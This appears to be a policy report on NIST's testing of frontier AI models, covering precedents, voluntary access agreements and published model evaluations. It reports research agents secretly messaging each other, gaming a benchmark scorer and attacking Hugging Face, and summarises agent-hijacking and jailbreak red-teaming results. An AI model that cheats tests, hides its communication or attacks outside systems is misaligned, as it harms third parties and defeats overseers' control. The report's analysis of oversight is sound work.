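NIST has since divided the programme into one for identifying people and one for analysing images. It says that both run continuously and that most tracks accept one submission per developer every four months. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the limit is partly meant to slow developers' tuning to the test data. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* reports a new accuracy threshold for entering the tests in which software searches a large gallery of faces. Biometric Update's *Face Recognition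 Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* reports that face and iris testing was paused for a system upgrade. It is unclear whether testing had fully resumed by December 2026.

Most of these tests use photographs of people who were not trying to fool the software, so the results measure how often it makes mistakes in ordinary use. The image-analysis programme comes closer to adversarial testing. One track tests whether software can spot "morphs", photographs that blend two faces so that two people can share a passport. But NIST prepares the morphs in advance, whereas a real forger could keep adjusting one until the software accepted it.

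### Subpoenas for collapsed buildings

NIST does have compulsory powers in one field, the investigation of building failures. When the World Trade Center fell in September 2001, no federal agency was clearly responsible for finding out why. A team of engineers, mostly volunteers, began work at the site in October, but they had trouble getting building records, and some of the steel was already gone. In May 2002, a witness told the U.S. House of Representatives that NIST's investigation would face the same obstacles unless it had subpoena power.

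The U.S. Congress' *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) lets NIST's director send a team of investigators after a building failure that kills many people or could have. The team must include outside experts and at least one NIST employee. It may enter the site, inspect records, test materials and take evidence away. The director can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

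Congress modelled these powers on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, but limited them. NIST does not assign blame, and nobody may use its report as evidence in a suit for damages. It must publish a report within 90 days of completing an investigation, but may not release information that the director finds might endanger the public. It cannot require any city or state to change its building code.

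NIST's World Trade Center investigation cost $16 million and involved about 200 people. They interviewed more than a thousand witnesses, analysed 236 pieces of steel and simulated each tower's collapse on computers. The 2005 report contained 30 recommendations.

Glenn Corbett, a fire scientist on NIST's advisory committee for the World Trade Center investigation, sharply criticized how NIST ran it. The House Committee on Science's *The Investigation of the World Trade Center Collapse* (2006) records his comments at a hearing in October 2005, where he spoke only for himself. He said NIST had been reluctant to use its subpoena power, and had treated the investigation as a research project and "waited for information to flow to them". He called NIST "an organization of exceptional scientists and engineers, not detectives", and suggested giving the job to the Chemical Safety Board, whose only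 role is to investigate accidents.

NIST's director, William Jeffrey, replied that he would use a subpoena "without hesitation" if he needed one. He was explaining why NIST had not invoked the act after Hurricane Katrina that year. He said that NIST's older powers also covered bridges and sewage plants, and that nobody had yet refused to give the agency documents.

Corbett's criticism seems partly fair. The full advisory committee had also urged NIST to use subpoenas when other measures failed, according to NIST's *NCST Advisory Committee Submits First Annual Report to Congress*. The committee was worried about the investigation of a 2003 nightclub fire in Rhode Island that killed 100 people, because police and private lawyers were holding some of the physical evidence. But it also praised the progress of both investigations, and NIST would have had no reason to issue subpoenas if it was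 getting what it needed by asking. It is hard to tell from outside whether NIST was timid or didn't meet much resistance.

NIST has rarely used the act, and its investigations have been slow. It had completed three by June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse* (2021). That month, part of Champlain Towers South, an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed and killed 98 people. NIST (2026) released its technical findings five years later and still had to write the final report. The team examined two dozen explanations and concluded that the collapse began three weeks before the building fell, when two connections between garage columns and the pool deck failed. ABC News' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026) reported that in some places the original design had less than half the strength the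 building code required.

Those findings were tough, and NIST reports that the advisory committee described the investigation as "thorough and comprehensive". But the designers and builders had gone out of business, so the case is weak evidence of how NIST would treat a powerful company it hoped to work with again.

### How far the precedents carry over to AI models

The precedents differ most in what the testers could examine. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are its closest equivalent to a cipher's published design.

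| Precedent | What NIST or outsiders could examine | Closest equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| AES and post-quantum contests | The complete design | The weights, published for everyone |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The complete design, but not how its authors chose the two points | Published weights, with secret training data |
| Face recognition | Compiled software on NIST's computers | A copy of the weights on NIST's computers |
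| Building failures | The site, records and witnesses | Logs, internal records and staff, after an incident |

Cryptographers design a cipher on the assumption that the attacker knows everything except the key, so they lose little by publishing the design. A developer that published a closed model would give away its most valuable property and let anyone retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Outsiders can still attack a closed model by sending it prompts, as contestants did in the Gray Swan competition, but they learn much less about why an attack works. Only open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, allow the kind of scrutiny that defeated SIKE.

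NIST could hold a contest for safeguards alone, in which developers publish their filters, such as one that blocks questions about biological weapons, and invite everyone to attack them. NIST might learn a good deal about which filters are weakest, but it would be unwise to deploy the winner unchanged. A filter has no equivalent of the secret key that protects a cipher whose design is public, so an attacker with a copy could test thousands of phrasings in private until one got through.

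Publishing attacks freely is also harder in AI testing. Castryck and Decru could release their whole attack because few people relied on SIKE, and those who did could switch to something else. Criminals can use a working jailbreak for a popular model the day it is published, and a dangerous answer about a virus stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. Withholding most of the attacks, as the Gray Swan researchers did, protects the public better but makes it harder for other researchers to check the work.

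NIST could also drop Rainbow from its contest without the designers' consent, which largely ended Rainbow's prospects. It has no such power over AI models, because developers can sell them without NIST selecting them first.

Dual_EC_DRBG is the most worrying precedent for AI. The generator had two suspicious points, but a frontier model has many billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, so a back door in it could be much harder to find. An evaluator that relies on the developer to explain the model is also in much the same position as NIST was when it relied on the NSA. The obvious defence is for the evaluator to employ enough specialists of its own to challenge the developer's explanations.

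The face recognition programme is probably the closest model for the NIST center. It keeps its test data private, publishes results under the developer's name and does not allow withdrawal after submission. These rules would all make sense for AI, and NIST could adopt them without a new law if developers agreed. Publishing a face recognition error rate is also fairly safe, because it does not tell an impostor which face to use. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation already resembles the face tests in some ways, such as withholding its data.

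Handing over the software would be harder with frontier models. NIST can run a face recognition algorithm on ordinary servers, but a frontier model needs racks of specialised chips, and NIST would have to protect a copy of the weights from foreign intelligence services. AI developers also have more bargaining power. NIST loses 1% of its field if one of 100 face recognition vendors objects to the terms, but perhaps a fifth of the models it most needs to test if one of the five or so leading AI developers does. And a developer with hundreds of millions of users needs a NIST score less than a small face recognition company does, unless large customers begin to ask for one.

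The building investigations show that NIST can hold compulsory powers and keep its other work. It has remained a non-regulatory agency since 2002, and the construction industry still cooperates with it on standards. NIST has no such powers for AI incidents. The October 2026 practices for developers include notifying the government, but they are voluntary. NIST could subpoena the drawings if a data centre's roof fell in and killed people, but could only request the logs if an AI agent running there shut down a hospital. Congress could write a law for serious AI incidents similar to the one for buildings.

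Several parts of the 2002 act would suit AI. The rule against releasing information that might endanger the public would let NIST leave a dangerous technique out of a report it would otherwise have to publish. The ban on using reports in damages suits should make engineers more willing to talk, though it also keeps useful evidence from victims. Victims can still get compensation, as the Surfside families and survivors did when they reached a settlement of more than $1 billion. The 2022 amendment in the U.S. Code's *Title 15* might also help, because it gives a NIST investigation priority over civil suits, which could otherwise limit its access to evidence as they did after the nightclub fire.

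Speed would be a problem, because a five-year investigation of an AI incident would end long after the developer had retired the model. But investigators could store an exact copy of the model and run it again, which nobody can do with a building. The Surfside team, for example, had to recreate the original concrete for its tests.

The act is a poor precedent for pre-deployment testing because it gives NIST powers only after a building has failed. Before then, local officials check the plans, inspect the site, and can refuse to let anyone move in. NIST has no equivalent inspector for AI developers.

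## What can NIST ask of an AI developer?

Since 2024, five developers have signed agreements that let the NIST center test their models before release. Neither NIST nor the companies seem to have published the agreements, so outsiders know the terms only from announcements, slides and spokespeople's remarks.

### The agreements

The center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two agreements on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the center access to "major new models" before and after their release. The center and the companies would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks. The center planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

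The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". It is not clear what changed. On 5 May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Neither announcement names Meta, which also builds large models.

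A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do, and whether a court would enforce it depends on the wording. The consortium's members signed a more formal kind of contract, called a CRADA. NIST calls the three newer deals "agreements", though they are probably memoranda too. The legal form may not matter much in practice, because even if NIST could sue a developer for withholding a model, it would be reluctant to if it hoped to get access to the next one.

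The best public list of terms is a single slide from March 2026. It lists access, the waiver of terms of service, and confidential sharing of results, which NIST says is meant to improve safeguards and evaluation methods. The public does not know which models count as "major", how early the center receives them, how many queries it may run, or how either side can end the arrangement. After the May announcement, *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted that the administration had not disclosed details of the agreements or any controls it expected to impose in response to test results.

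### One test, from request to feedback

NIST has not said whether its staff request particular unreleased models for the center to test or wait for developers to offer them.

The developer then supplies a version of the model. According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need such a version to find out what the model can do, because an ordinary one may refuse questions it could answer. They also need the version that customers will get, with its filters switched on, to find out how easily an attacker can get past them. The developer may also keep training the model after handing it over, in which case the test results might not apply to the model it releases.

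Next, the two sides have to agree on what the testing will cover. The center's mission emphasizes cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but NIST hasn't said publicly who makes the final decision about the scope of a particular test. A developer could presumably accept a test of the model's hacking ability and decline a test of whether it deceives its users.

NIST also has not published how long its testers usually get. The June 2026 executive order asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to some models, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA, rather than NIST, decides which models qualify. Time matters a good deal in adversarial testing. A team with a 60% chance of finding a serious fault in four weeks has only about a 37% chance in two, if the chance is the same each week.

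Some of the testing may take place in classified facilities. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the three companies' models would be tested there, although NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. Specialists from other agencies could then use secret material that the center cannot use in its own evaluations.

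The center finds these specialists through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency taskforce it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories among the founding members. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop tests and assess risks together and carry out red-teaming exercises, and their experts may join the center's evaluations of particular models.

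The taskforce also passes findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", in the words of NIST's slides. A developer might want to know what those uses are before handing over a model without safeguards, because the NSA, for example, breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones.

Finally, the center tells the developer what it found. The developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead.

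### What NIST cannot require

The table lists some things a tester might need and how far NIST can go to get them.

| What a tester might need | What NIST can do |
|---|---|
| A new model before release | Ask for it, relying on an agreement if the developer has signed one |
| Records of how the developer trained the model | Ask, though no published term mentions them |
| A later release date | Ask, but the developer sets the date |
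| A repair | Recommend it, since NIST describes product improvements as "voluntary" |
| An inquiry after an incident | Ask the developer to let investigators in |

A developer that ignored a serious warning would still be taking a political risk. In May 2026 Axios mentioned reports that the White House was considering some form of clearance for new models before release. The center could pass its concerns to officials with more power, and a company might well delay a launch to avoid a fight with them. But the risk would depend on who was in the White House and how much they cared.

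Without access to training records, testers can show that a finished model misbehaves, but often not why. The developer may, for example, have rewarded the model for reaching a goal by any available route, or trained it to cooperate with other agents. The developer needs to know the cause to be confident that a fix will work, and outsiders need to know it to check the developer's explanation.

### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

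OpenAI had a serious incident of this kind in July 2026. It was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Agents cannot break into roughly 30–40% of the target programs in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in the folder names of a shared software store.

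About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the flags without breaking in, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

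An agreement on pre-deployment testing might not have helped. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the attack happened during the company's own tests. A promise of access to major new models before public release may not cover such a model.

NIST could not open an inquiry, and it does not appear to have asked OpenAI for one. The independent investigation came from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, which sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. The terms show what a well-regarded outsider can get by agreement:

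- OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was out of scope, and so were the company's own investigation and its planned fixes.
- The investigators received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms.
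- METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

Wijk and colleagues used AI models to analyze the material because there was far too much of it to read. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could and noticed no specific lies, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

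A researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have explained why they followed one another's requests so readily. Investigating this promising explanation was also out of scope, and OpenAI removed from the public report some details of how it had trained the research model.

Still, OpenAI gave the investigators more than it had first offered. It planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators also wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

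The government's response was voluntary too. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised tests of the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators when preparing for incidents. A developer that does so could agree on terms with them before an incident, when it has less to hide.

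### Agreements with outside evaluators

The center can do some of its work without privileged access. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, though its safeguards will be on and the developer's terms may forbid some attacks. For this testing the center mostly needs good questions, and it has signed cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with outside organisations to help develop them.

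Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, announced its CRADA with the center in February 2025. The first result of the agreement, a benchmark called DualChem, came out 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it contains 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a compound. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got around half the questions right. The best got about 67% right.

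Models often answered questions even when they identified the knowledge as open to misuse. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This finding is useful for understanding safeguards in general, but it doesn't show how much a model would help someone make a weapon, because answering a question correctly is much easier than carrying out the work.

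The government chose chemistry as the subject. NIST can set the direction in an agreement with an outside evaluator because the evaluator is not handing over its own product for inspection.

NIST's work with OpenMined, a privacy software nonprofit, might eventually make developers less nervous about giving NIST access. It aims to make evaluations possible when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). For example, a developer could keep its model on its own computers and NIST could keep its questions secret, while software ran the test and gave both sides only the results they had agreed to share. That would address developers' worries about theft, but not their worries about how their models score.

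### The September pact

In late September 2026 the White House announced another voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), give the staff in charge of this work enough authority, bring in outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found no enforcement mechanism.

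Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set themselves a deadline of 31 December for each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold the first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

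The pact gives NIST no obvious role. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. An auditor hired by a company has even more reason than NIST to avoid offending it, because the company can hire a different one next year. NIST could help by writing a standard for what such an audit should cover, which would make it harder for a company to find an easy one.

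The pact has some supporters outside the industry. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

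### Does trust get more than compulsion would?

Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade body, welcomed the center's May agreements and called the center the right institution for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis", Nextgov/FCW reported. The broader argument is that a willing developer can offer help that would be hard to require by law. An engineer might mention that nobody has looked closely at the model's browsing tool, or explain in detail why a filter keeps failing. A company under orders would be more likely to hand over only what the law required and send other questions to its lawyers.

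There is some evidence for this view. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI credited its work with NIST for revealing two vulnerabilities that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes voluntary work in which US and UK government testers helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix weaknesses. By May 2026 the NIST center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Both original partners had stayed through a change of president, and three more had joined.

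Critics reply that testers whom developers can turn away will ask for less. METR's report contains unusually direct evidence of this. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside testers, and admitted that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and, to their credit, disclosed the problem, but other testers may feel the same pressure and not mention it.

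A reader commenting on the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that plane crash investigators get. The reader suggested that a law should require this access after sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not allow it voluntarily. METR had itself called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' investigations, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

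NIST may be able to push AI developers harder than METR can, because a company would probably find it more embarrassing to turn away the US government than a nonprofit. But NIST also wants the same companies' help with its guidelines, which could make it less willing to push.

Before talking to a developer, the testers could write down which model versions, how many weeks and which records a thorough test needs. Someone outside the center could later compare that list with what the testers requested and what they got. If they requested much less than they listed, that would support the critics. This would be a better check than counting refusals, because developers might grant every request either out of generosity or because NIST had learned not to ask for much.

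It would also help to know what share of reported faults developers fix, how quickly they fix them, and whether they offer less access after a finding they dislike. Ideally, one could compare these figures with those from a regulator that can require developers to provide a model. A high repair rate alone would not show that voluntary agreements work better than compulsion, because developers have their own reasons to fix flaws that criminals could exploit.

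NIST does not appear to have published any of these figures. Most of the public reports of success come from the developers and their government partners, who have little reason to publicize a refused request or an unfixed fault. These reports are decent evidence that voluntary testing finds specific security flaws, where the developer and the tester want much the same thing. They are much weaker evidence about findings that would delay a profitable launch, and there the critics have the stronger argument for now because of the METR footnote.

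Trust and compulsion can also work together. NIST's building investigators have subpoena power but usually get documents by asking. A similar power held in reserve might make AI developers more forthcoming, though it might also make them more guarded in routine conversations with the center. Congress could limit that risk by restricting the power to serious incidents and keeping the testing agreements voluntary.

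## What have NIST's tests of AI models found?

The NIST center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it has published results for named models in fewer than a dozen reports. The most detailed reports cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 the center found that these models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones and mostly easier to misuse, although its most impressive attacks in testing were on American products.

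### Attacks on American products

In late 2024 the center and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by CAISI, is better evidence of the testers' skill.

The staff used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, to test an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was one of the best at resisting hijacking, and the strongest known attack worked only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the two governments then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on one random set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for. A developer that relied on the published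 attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

The testers also tried attacks with five different malicious goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If attempts were independent, even an attack with a 10% chance of success would work at least once in 25 tries about 93% of the time, so almost every attempt probably failed in some scenarios. An attacker would probably have needed a different method to succeed in those.

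The two vulnerabilities that OpenAI's engineers had at first dismissed were in one of the company's agents. CyberScoop reported that the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to. The researchers got past OpenAI's safeguards by combining the flaws with a known hijacking technique. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. A static benchmark would have been very unlikely to find this problem, because the attack needed both ordinary software flaws and a weakness in the AI model.

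Anthropic gave a similar account of its work with the American and British testers. The testers found ways around its models' filters, including a "universal" jailbreak that worked for many different requests. Anthropic said it had redesigned its safeguards in response, because blocking that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. They show that the testers can find serious faults, but not how many other faults the testers found or missed.

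### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The center published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, as the AI Action Plan had directed. It tested three models from the company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

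- The best American model did better than V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.
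- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The jailbreak gap is so large that sampling error could hardly explain it. The hijacking result is harder to interpret because the announcement gives only a ratio. A twelvefold ratio could mean rates of 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%.

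Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the researchers warned their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was less cautious, saying in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

### Was the comparison fair?

Lutnick's description fits GPT-5 better than it fits American models in general. The scores in the table below are percentages of tasks solved. CAISI published them in December 2025 with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

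| Benchmark | Best American score | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
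| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American score on all eight benchmarks. But it beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with downloadable weights, on every benchmark except the two for hacking. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could not have chosen GPT-5 or Opus 4. It might reasonably have preferred DeepSeek based on these scores, though the security results would have counted against DeepSeek. The center's defenders can reply that most customers can buy GPT-5, and that the center tested gpt-oss and published its scores.

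The cost comparison was also narrow, although it makes sense to compare the prices of models that perform about equally well. NIST's heading claimed that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the claim rested on one cheaper American model, GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

How well the security results apply depends on how people use the models. The center ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through DeepSeek's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). That is the right test for a business that hosts the model itself, but it leaves out any filters DeepSeek adds to its service.

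The test of political content covers only Chinese government narratives, so it cannot show whether American models have slants of their own. The center's mandate covers foreign influence, which explains the choice. To its credit, the center also reported a result that complicated its findings, which was that Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English.

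### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

The center answered some of these objections in its next DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put it close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old.

The two sides disagreed mostly because they used different tests. On six of the center's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro scored within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, which covered hacking, abstract reasoning and translating code between programming languages.

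Those three benchmarks, on which V4 Pro did badly, made up half of the total weight, because the center weighted five subject areas equally and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. If the center had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, the three would have made up a third, and the lag would probably have been shorter.

There are good reasons to take the three results seriously, however. Two come from tests whose questions are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on the answers. The center also committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, which is good evidence that it didn't choose the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. And it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. The hacking result is the weakest of the three, because the center tested V4 Pro on only some of the tasks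 and estimated the rest statistically.

The center combined the results into one ability score for each model. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% range of plus or minus 28. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

The center nearly reversed its 2025 finding on cost. This time it explained how it chose the American model for comparison. It excluded models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The center listed this result among its key findings, even though the administration had advertised the opposite.

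### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. It rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

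The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. The margins appear to be standard errors, so a 95% range would be about twice as wide.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
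| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. The center agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions are private.

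The safeguard tests had mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of the center's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

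GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it. It withstood more attempts by the center's automated attacker than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American ones. This was a small test, with one malicious goal, one delivery method and five runs.

In the safeguard and hijacking tests, the American models ran with their developers' extra filters on, while the Chinese models ran without any. The center said this matched how people would actually use the models, since someone who downloads a model gets no outside filter unless they add one. This setup compares the products fairly, but it is a poor way to compare how well the companies trained their models.

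A bigger problem is that an attacker with the weights can skip clever prompts and alter the model so that it stops refusing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that they can also run copies where nobody can monitor them. The NIST center did not test an altered version of GLM-5.2, so it measured how well the safeguards would stop an attacker who makes little effort. It acknowledged that its results were only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

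### Kimi K3, with the British

The American and British testers worked together again in July 2026 to test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before its target date for releasing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and the testers ran a limited set of evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

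On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result in these tasks is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

The testers also had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

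Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best models in earlier tests had succeeded in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But one success shows that the model can do it, and a criminal could run it again after a failure. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

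The evaluators were cautious about applying this result to real companies because the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, and was built with a route to the end. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and the center published its assessment on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

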